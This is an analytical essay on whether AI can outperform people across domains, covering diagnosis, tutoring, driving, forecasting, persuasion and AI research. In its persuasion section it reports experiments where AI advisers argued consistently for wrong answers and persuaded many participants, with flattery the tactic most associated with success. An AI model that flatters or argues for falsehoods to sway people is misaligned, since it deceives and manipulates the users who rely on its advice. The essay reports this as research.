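Medicine is one of the few parts of ordinary life where a machine has clearly beaten professionals in a direct comparison. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians, who could use reference materials, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

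Generalists may be the wrong comparison for such cases, since a neurologist would surely do better than they did on a rare disease of the nerves. The study also included more typical emergency cases, which are much closer to a generalist's daily work, and on those the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. These cases are better evidence that the system would outperform the doctor most patients see.

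The study measured only part of a doctor's job. A doctor can't press on a simulated patient's abdomen, and a simulated patient can't be too embarrassed to mention a symptom. Doctors also have to persuade people to take their medicine, because a correct diagnosis does little good if the patient ignores it.

### Teaching

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor, and maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates this to more than a year of typical progress and reports that stronger pupils gained most.

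Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Pupils made similarly small gains with and without the site's AI tutor, which they seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 30 instructors at an American university, compared sections of the same courses with and without an AI tutor. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

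The students differed in age, country and subject, so we can't tell for certain why their results differed. One plausible explanation is that the tutor helped most where a teacher made sure pupils used it properly. The university students may have let it do work they would have learned from doing themselves.

All three trials measured the effect of giving students an AI tutor, not whether the AI teaches better than a person. A tutor that knows more mathematics than any teacher could still be worse at getting a bored 12-year-old to attempt the next problem. The Tennessee trial suggests that motivating pupils matters a good deal, because those who never ask for an explanation can't benefit from one.

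### Driving and housework

Waymo's driverless taxis provide more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, including themselves, so we would expect them to cause only about three deaths over that distance.

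On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Almost any human driver would have understood what the police wanted, including many who are more likely than a Waymo car to injure someone.

Whether Waymo's cars are better drivers than people depends on how we divide driving into domains. They have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they may be worse at dealing with roadworks and police, which we could count as a separate domain. A passenger has good reason to care more about the injuries. A regulator also has to consider that thousands of cars could make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of separate drivers would be unlikely to do.

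Housework has been harder for machines than driving. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. Joanna Stern tried it for The Wall Street Journal in *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Got Weird* (2025). A person controlled the robot remotely the whole time, and it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

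In the same year, engineers at Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though the robots did not always succeed. These demonstrations are more than a year old, so today's robots may be able to do more.

### Three reasons for falling short

Stern's test is unusually informative because a person was operating Neo remotely. Neo was slow even though its operator had a lifetime's experience with fridges. The slowness therefore came from the robot's hands, motors and remote controls, and is not evidence that machines are unintelligent.

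A machine may do worse than a person because it lacks the ability, because it lacks a body or access to what it needs, or because people want a human to do the job. We can tell the first cause from the second by giving a person the machine's equipment, as 1X did, or by giving both the same information, as psychologists did when comparing chimpanzees with students. If the person still does better, the machine lacks some ability. The model lacked ability on the crowded chart at Epoch, because it had the tools and examples it needed. When a diagnostic system misses a swollen abdomen because it has no hands, the cause is the lack of a body.

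The distinction between lacking ability and lacking access is less sharp for skills that can be learned only with a body. A skilled potter knows things about clay that are hard to write down. A machine that had never touched clay might lack both hands and this knowledge. Giving it hands would only let it start learning. The law can also withhold access because of a lack of ability. Waymo's cars cannot now use Californian freeways because the state barred them over how they drove.

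Bostrom and Yudkowsky both define superintelligence by cognitive performance, so a machine that lacked only a body could meet their definitions. It would not yet be better than people at everything they do, because it could not do physical work such as helping someone get out of bed.

### When people want a human

The World Chess Championship is a contest between people. The chess program Stockfish would win it easily if the rules allowed, but nobody thinks worse of Stockfish's chess because it can't become champion. The public wants to know which person plays best, and a machine's victory wouldn't show that.

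Other goods depend on one particular human. If your brother has insulted you, an apology from a wise and eloquent stranger is no substitute for one from him, and making the stranger more intelligent would not help. Asking whether more intelligence would help seems a good way to recognise goods that depend on who provides them. If it would not help, a machine's failure to provide the good is not a shortfall in intelligence.

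Parenthood involves both skills and a relationship. A machine could in principle be better than any parent at settling a baby, noticing an illness and knowing when to be strict. It would not be the child's mother, but neither would any other person, however good with children. If "everything" included such relationships, no human could be better than another at everything, and there would be little point in asking whether a machine could be.

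It is less clear whether friendship requires a human. Much of what friends do for each other takes skill, such as listening well or giving honest advice. A friend must also care about you, and people disagree about whether a machine could, in which case friendship would not require a human. If a machine couldn't care, some people would say it lacked an emotional ability, and others would say it was the wrong kind of thing to be a friend. Neither would mean that it was worse than a human at reasoning about your problems.

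Someone who believes in uniform superiority could overuse this exception, explaining away any failure by saying that people just prefer humans. One check is to hide who did the work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identify images from recent AI models only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. If buyers like such a picture less only after learning where it came from, they partly wanted a human artist, but if they like it less before anyone tells them, the picture itself is worse.

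It is much harder to hide whether a person or a machine is doing the work when it happens face to face, and sometimes a human presence helps get the work done. A pupil may practise fractions because she doesn't want to disappoint her teacher, but not mind disappointing a program. Whether this counts against the machine depends on the goal. If the goal is for her to learn fractions, the machine has done worse, even if the reason is that it isn't human, and its makers would have to find another way to make her want to practise. But if her parents want her to spend the day with someone who was once a child, improving the machine's teaching won't give them that.

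## Prediction, persuasion and leadership

A machine may also fail to beat people at a job because extra intelligence does little to improve anyone's performance at it. Nobody, however clever, can predict the result of a fair lottery. If running a company or a country is partly like that, a machine far ahead of us in mathematics might still run one no better than a capable person.

### Engineers and chief executives

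In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They expected AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, and assumed for the sake of argument that someone would build a system far better than all of today's humans at many things. But they thought intelligence would help much more in some fields than in others. They considered it uncontroversial, for example, that AI would be better at playing chess than at teaching kindergarten.

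Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if the product can be judged on its own merits. Engineers can test a bridge design for strength and cost before anyone builds the bridge, and a user can try out a piece of software. A plan to maximise a company's value over the next ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Long-term goals are also harder to train for. A system that gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions rarely receives a useful signal if any action can lead to a dead end. With a 1 per cent risk of a dead end at each action, 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 actions, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company cannot do.

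Barak and Edelman then compare two imaginary firms, one that uses AI for every job, including chief executive, and one that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive could follow the reasoning and check whether market share rose. To do better than the human, the AI chief executive would need plans that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because of what happens in thousands of possible continuations. The firm would have to follow such a plan blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that these plans would work in an unpredictable world, or that a sensible board would agree to one.

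The division between kinds of work is less clear than this suggests. One reader pointed out that scientists make long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many chief executives, however, think mainly about the next quarter. The Riemann hypothesis also suggests that AI can handle a long chain of steps, at least when a computer can check the result.

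The human executive's place in the second firm may not be secure either. Barak and Edelman accept that a human partner would now presumably add nothing to a chess program. The same could become true in business if the adviser's recommendations were usually better than the executive's changes to them.

### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership rewards intelligence less than other work does. As evidence, they cite the results of cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army, which come from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

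| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
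| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

The leaders scored lower than the doctors, economists and lawyers, although they earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Even the heads of large firms scored far below that.

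But the table only shows who gets these jobs, and doesn't measure how well they do them. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so doctors would have high scores even if intelligence made no difference to their patients. Voters and company boards also look for charm, experience and ambition. To measure how much intelligence helps a chief executive, we would have to compare firms whose leaders differed in intelligence but were otherwise alike.

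Chief executives of larger firms also tend to have higher scores and higher pay. Intelligence may help people run large firms, or large firms may prefer clever candidates. Neither explanation suggests that intelligence stops being useful in the most senior jobs.

A weak link between intelligence and leadership would be enough to produce the figure for large firms. Suppose their chief executives are three standard deviations above average in the mix of qualities that gets people the job, and that this mix has a correlation of 0.28 with intelligence. By the same calculation as for the great mathematician, we would expect their intelligence to be about 0.84 standard deviations above average (0.28 × 3), almost exactly the figure in the table.

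Under that assumption, the returns to intelligence are low but don't diminish. A machine eight standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else that matters would score 2.24 on the mixture (0.28 × 8). It would be a better candidate than nearly 99 per cent of people but worse than the typical head of a large firm. If it were also one standard deviation above average in the other qualities, it would score about 3.2 and be a better candidate than the typical head too. Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold so far beyond the human range, but nothing in the Swedish scores suggests that it wouldn't.

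Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer leaders, because firms that pay their chief executives so much should have noticed if this were true. Their argument assumes that boards can tell how good a chief executive is. But Barak and Edelman also say that success and failure can be hard to distinguish even with hindsight, and give Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for 20 years, as an example.

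### How much foresight better information can buy

Their more fundamental argument is that companies, economies and countries are chaotic, in the loose sense that small initial differences grow into large ones. A forecaster's errors therefore increase with time, until the forecast is no better than a simple rule such as assuming an average year. Beyond that point, a brilliant forecaster has no advantage over a mediocre one who knows the rule.

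Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days, and one forecaster measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely than another. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after 20 days the more precise forecaster's error is about as large as the other's was at the start. The extra precision therefore extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days.

| Improvement in precision | Extra days of useful forecast |
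|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 billion times | 60 |

If an ordinary weather forecast is useful for ten days, one that starts from measurements a billion times more accurate is useful for 70 days, but neither can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

The calculation depends heavily on how long errors take to double, which nobody knows for politics or business. If errors about a market doubled every two years, the same thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by 20 years. Even in a chaotic system, some things are easy to predict. We don't know whether it will rain in Stockholm on 3 July, but we can be confident that July will be warmer than January, and a company planning to sell ice cream needs to know only that. A small gain in foresight can also be valuable in competition, since someone who can forecast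 30 days ahead has a large advantage over rivals who can forecast only ten.

### Steering without seeing far ahead

A strategist can often manage without long forecasts by correcting mistakes as they appear. A ship that starts one kilometre off course, and whose error doubles every two days, will be 1,024 kilometres off course after 20 days if nobody steers it. A navigator who brings it back to within one kilometre every two days will never let it drift more than two kilometres, while one who can see just as far ahead but corrects it only every eight days will let it drift up to 16.

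Chaos alone doesn't make intelligence useless to a leader. Machines could be good at adjusting to events as they unfold, because they react quickly and can watch many things at once. They could also hedge. A manufacturer that buys parts from two suppliers doesn't need to predict which one will fail, though it helps to know how likely a failure is and how much the extra security costs. Adjusting has limits too, because some mistakes are irreversible and leaders sometimes have little power to change course.

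Barak and Edelman could accept most of this. Steering consists of many small decisions, which an AI adviser could explain and a human could approve. The AI executive would then have an advantage mainly because it didn't have to wait for human approval. That advantage could be decisive for a firm that trades shares, but it would hardly matter to one that takes five years to build a factory.

### Predictions about the limits of intelligence

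The journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly argues against the idea that a superintelligence could simply outthink the world. He believes chess has misled people, because a chess program can look ahead using the known result of every move, while someone planning a war can't. Much of the knowledge a superintelligence would need is in people's heads or in private databases. Some of it doesn't exist yet, since engineers designing a rocket have to learn by building and testing it. Lee also doubts that AI would have any special power of persuasion. He says people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, and an AI would start without any friendships.

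The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expressed similar doubts as testable predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained people already perform about as well as possible at such tasks, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

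### AI against the best human forecasters

The best-known human standard for prediction is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone whose predictions are unusually accurate. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. ForecastBench converts this into an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 50.

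In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special preparation score just over 61. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9 per cent to every event that happened and 31.1 per cent to every event that didn't. The best human and AI forecasters are therefore still closer to guessing than to perfect prediction.

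AI caught up with superforecasters quickly. An earlier analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would match them in November 2026. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged that it probably already had. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had also overtaken the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events and require more judgement than forecasting a statistic.

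The comparison has a serious weakness, which the Institute acknowledges. Its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the Institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the complaint is fair. The superforecasters' scores also rest on only 57 resolved market questions, according to *The copier line*, a detailed analysis of the scores, and these carry as much weight in the index as 521 questions about statistics.

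The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by giving humans and AI the same questions at the same time. In each tournament, it compares the combined predictions of ten professional forecasters with those of about ten of the best AI bots, which cannot see the humans' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

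| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the last figure. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. The best individual forecasters may still be human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

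De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains how bots can forecast so well with what he considers worse judgement than ours. He is a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Human forecasters, he says, often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. His company's system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. It read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels.

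So far AI has matched teams of trained humans at forecasting without clearly passing them, which agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But the prediction is only now being seriously tested, because in 2025 the bots were so far behind that it was bound to look right. If people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should stay roughly level with them; otherwise, it should pull ahead over the next year or two.

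AI forecasts are already better value than human ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A government that wanted 10,000 forecasts within a week could get them only from AI, even if each was no better than a good human forecaster's.

### How much better a forecaster could be

Scott Alexander discusses the limit on forecasting accuracy in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). Daniel Reeves makes the case for a low limit. He co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and cinema takings, which found that prediction markets did only 3 to 6 per cent better than simple statistical models. Perhaps the models had captured nearly everything anyone could know, and the rest was chance.

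Alexander replies that sport is a misleading example because leagues try to make games unpredictable. American football, for instance, keeps teams evenly matched by capping what they can spend on players, whereas politics has no such rule. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than guessing 50 per cent every time, while the professional forecasters' score on Metaculus was 0.13 better. Human forecasters have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty about world events as the sports results suggest is possible.

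He then estimates how well AI might forecast, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. He gets a second estimate, 65, from the best forecasting team's lead over ordinary professionals. His third, 85, is based on chess, where programs can now beat top players after giving up more than two pawns.

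These improvements would make only a modest practical difference. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, the improved forecasters would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. Alexander admits that the calculation is very rough, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 per cent. Still, the calculation suggests that a superintelligence could be clearly the best forecaster in the world and be surprised by many elections.

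Leaders also need conditional forecasts, which are harder than the kind most forecasting tournaments include. Tetlock's superforecasters might estimate whether a company will lose market share next year, but its chief executive wants to know what will happen if the company cuts its prices. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

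Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a leader what to do. Suppose companies that cut their prices usually lose market share the next year. The cuts may have caused the losses, or the companies may have cut prices because they were already in trouble. The Institute is studying this difference with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. No one can do that with a real company, which is one reason nobody yet knows how well an AI would do as a chief executive.

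Humans and AI can also both be wrong. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These seven mathematical problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize. When both sides miss something foreseeable, a tie between them is poor evidence that either has reached the limit of what can be predicted.

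### AI against champion debaters

In persuasion, unlike in forecasting, AI has clearly moved ahead of skilled humans in experiments. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that language models could out-persuade people who had an incentive to succeed. But most people have little practice at changing strangers' minds, so this study did not yet test the models against trained humans.

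*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, chosen at random. They rated the proposal again after the discussion, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

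The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
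|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. No individual did better than the AI once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance.

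The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the experimenters made the AI write short messages at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters, so word for word it was no more persuasive than the best people. At its normal speed, it could give a reader far more information in 14 minutes. Whether that makes it the better persuader depends on whether each side is allowed to work at its natural speed, as it would be in a real campaign.

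These results weaken the idea that skilled persuaders are already close to the limit of persuasion. If the coached debaters had been near it, nothing could have moved opinions about 40 per cent further than they did. The results also partly answer the doubt raised by the dog and its bone, because opinions can be moved further than the best human persuaders had managed. But they don't show where the limit is. A machine that wrote ten times as much might be no more persuasive, since people can read only so fast.

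Lee's point about trust is only partly tested, because all the conversations were between strangers and in writing, the medium that suits AI best. A friend talking in person might still be more persuasive than any chatbot. Outside an experiment, people can also end the conversation or ask a rival AI for the other side.

### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which is different from changing their opinion of a policy. The last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to testing this. AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Donors end up with less money, but many are glad to have given it, so the result is better evidence that AI can change behaviour than that it can make people harm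 themselves.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied advice that was bad for the recipient. Participants answered tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. They did not know that some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

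| | Adviser always right | Adviser always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

The percentages show how often the adviser persuaded people. Those who could check the results soon learned to ignore a bad adviser, but it persuaded those who couldn't nearly half the time. In a separate experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent. An AI starts with no friends, as Lee says, but people seem to trust it more than they trust a human stranger. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

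However, each question had two possible answers, and students who tried the questions beforehand got only 47 per cent right, slightly worse than chance. People who know they are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The stakes were also low, and people would presumably be more careful with their savings or their vote.

So nobody has yet shown that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about persuasion, although the reason they gave for their prediction now looks doubtful. A closer test would give each participant £50 to keep, then have AI systems and experienced salespeople try to talk them into handing it over for nothing. That test would still leave out frauds that take months, in which the victim comes to think of the swindler as a friend.

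## Whether AI's weak domains will catch up, and whether it matters for power

A mathematician working with an AI model has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI has out-argued world champion debaters. Yet none of the models Epoch AI tested this autumn could do any of Epoch's ordinary tasks to the standard it expects of employees. A gap like this might close within a few years or never, depending on its cause.

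### Explanations of unevenness

Companies improve their models largely by rewarding correct answers, so verifiable tasks are easier to train on. But judging a novel takes a reader days, and the next reader may disagree. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they point out that most tests of whether it can automate its own development use easily verified tasks, and that expert reviewers rejected the papers agents wrote on open-ended research questions.

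Companies also choose which skills to work on. Hong and colleagues compare training a model for a benchmark to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, discusses a popular measure of AI progress by the independent evaluator METR. The measure estimates how long a task AI can complete. For recent models, that length was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. But the measure covers only coding, which AI companies care about more than almost anything else.

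It is hard to tell whether the gap between AI's strong and weak domains is growing. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge freelance projects done by AI, the best pass rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months. On the FrontierMath problems, models had reached 94 per cent by September, so they can gain at most six more points. The difference between the two scores will probably shrink, even if AI's mathematics improves faster than its freelance work.

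Another explanation is a shortage of examples to train on. The internet is full of proofs, programs and arguments, but it has few recordings of a good teacher noticing that a child is about to cry, and no record of what the teacher was thinking. Companies can sometimes make up for missing data. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes how they build imitations of Slack, Gmail and other office software for agents to practise on. Engineers can imitate Gmail closely because it is a program, but nobody can simulate a young child's behaviour that closely.

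In a passage from the 1990s that Yampolskiy quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that computers' abilities are uneven compared with ours because the human brain is good at things that have long mattered for survival and bad at things that haven't. He pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly being flooded by computers, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. He expected the peaks to be under water within half a century, or by the 2040s.

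The three explanations overlap, but they disagree about some domains.

| Domain | Easy to check? | Plenty of data? | Long important for survival? | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | No | Ahead |
| Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No | Partly | Behind in 2025 |
| Written persuasion | Partly | Yes | Partly | Ahead |
| Choosing research questions | No | No | No | Behind |

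Anyone can see whether a kitchen is tidy, so difficulty of checking doesn't explain why robots struggled to tidy one. Choosing research questions did nothing for our ancestors' survival, so Moravec's explanation wrongly predicts that it should be easy for AI. A shortage of data fits all four rows, but this is weak support because there are only four examples, all hand-picked, and "plenty" is vague enough to fit almost anything.

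The explanations also imply different ways of catching up. If the obstacle is checking results, a weak domain should improve once there is an easy and reliable way to judge them, such as a model that marks essays as well as a good editor. If the obstacle is data, it should improve when companies collect more or models learn from less. Only the explanation based on brains gives much reason to expect a permanent gap. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect one, though Moravec himself did not.

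AI models have begun to overcome a weakness that looked built-in, their difficulty learning from experience. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play a board game ten times to see whether they improve. Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first to improve substantially. Learning one board game is much easier than learning a job, but a machine that learns from practice needs fewer examples in advance, so this ability could help in many domains at once.

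Planning may be similar. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, mentions a common expectation that once AI can plan and correct its own errors well enough to finish a project of several weeks, it should be able to finish one of several months too. If a few missing abilities of this kind explain most of AI's weaknesses, the weaknesses could disappear together. That would make a machine much more likely to end up ahead in every domain, as the calculation with 20 domains showed.

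### Whether AI could repair its own weaknesses

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The main argument that unevenness is temporary extends his reasoning from machines that design better machines to machines that are better at everything:

1. Designing AI is one domain, and AI will become far better than people at it.
2. A system far better than people at designing AI can build an AI that surpasses people in any other domain, unless people have already reached the ceiling there.
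3. Someone will use the system to do this in every domain where AI is still behind.
4. Therefore, superiority in AI design leads to superiority in every domain that has room for it.

People who make this argument usually expect the last step to follow quickly. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes economic models in which automated AI research produces many years of progress in months.

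Steven Pinker's doubt about who would pay for a machine that can do everything applies to the third premise. A company might not build a superhuman nursery teacher if it cost a billion dollars. But if automated researchers could develop one for a few thousand dollars, a single interested customer would be enough reason to build it.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which assumes that skill at AI research can produce any other skill without slow feedback from the real world. Suppose that improving a system takes ten rounds of redesign and testing. Each redesign takes human researchers 30 days and automated ones one day. Each test takes a day in number theory and a year in a nursery, where the researchers want to see how the children develop.

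| Skill | Ten rounds with human researchers | Ten rounds with automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 310 days | 20 days |
| Nursery teaching | 10.8 years | 10.0 years |

Automating AI research makes progress in number theory more than 15 times as fast, but progress in nursery teaching only 8 per cent faster. On these figures, rapid progress in AI research would make AI's abilities more uneven for a decade before making them less so.

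Skipping the slow tests is risky. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did very well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that doctors had noticed the infection, which is useless to a doctor who hasn't. A more capable AI researcher might have spotted this mistake by reading the code, but other mistakes would show up only when the tool was used in hospitals.

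Defenders of the argument can reply that ten rounds is far too many. A person can become a good nursery teacher in a few years, so the skill doesn't require decades of trials. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could also work in a thousand nurseries at once and pool what it learned, which would give it a thousand years of classroom experience in one year. It could not quickly find out how its methods affected the children at 15, but most human teachers never find that out either, and the machine only has to be better than they are.

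This reply seems strong enough to defend a version of the argument in which AI catches up more slowly. A superhuman AI researcher would probably still need access to real nurseries, patients and customers, and people would have to grant that access. This could delay AI's superiority in some domains by years, but it is no reason to think that people would stay ahead for good.

### How good AI is at AI research

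The first premise is easier to test, because companies already use AI to develop AI. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

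In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise may not purely reflect greater ability. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such code is fairly easy to test, so a lack of verification is unlikely to explain the lower rate. Ability is evidently uneven within AI research too, and a system could be superhuman at some of it and mediocre at the rest.

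Choosing what to work on seems to be one of AI's weaker skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. This weakness can limit the speed of a whole project even if it affects less than half the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 for coding and experiments and 40 for choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. Even if AI does them instantly, the project takes 40 days, so a much larger speedup would require AI to get better at choosing questions and interpreting results.

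Epoch AI tested both parts together by asking models to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

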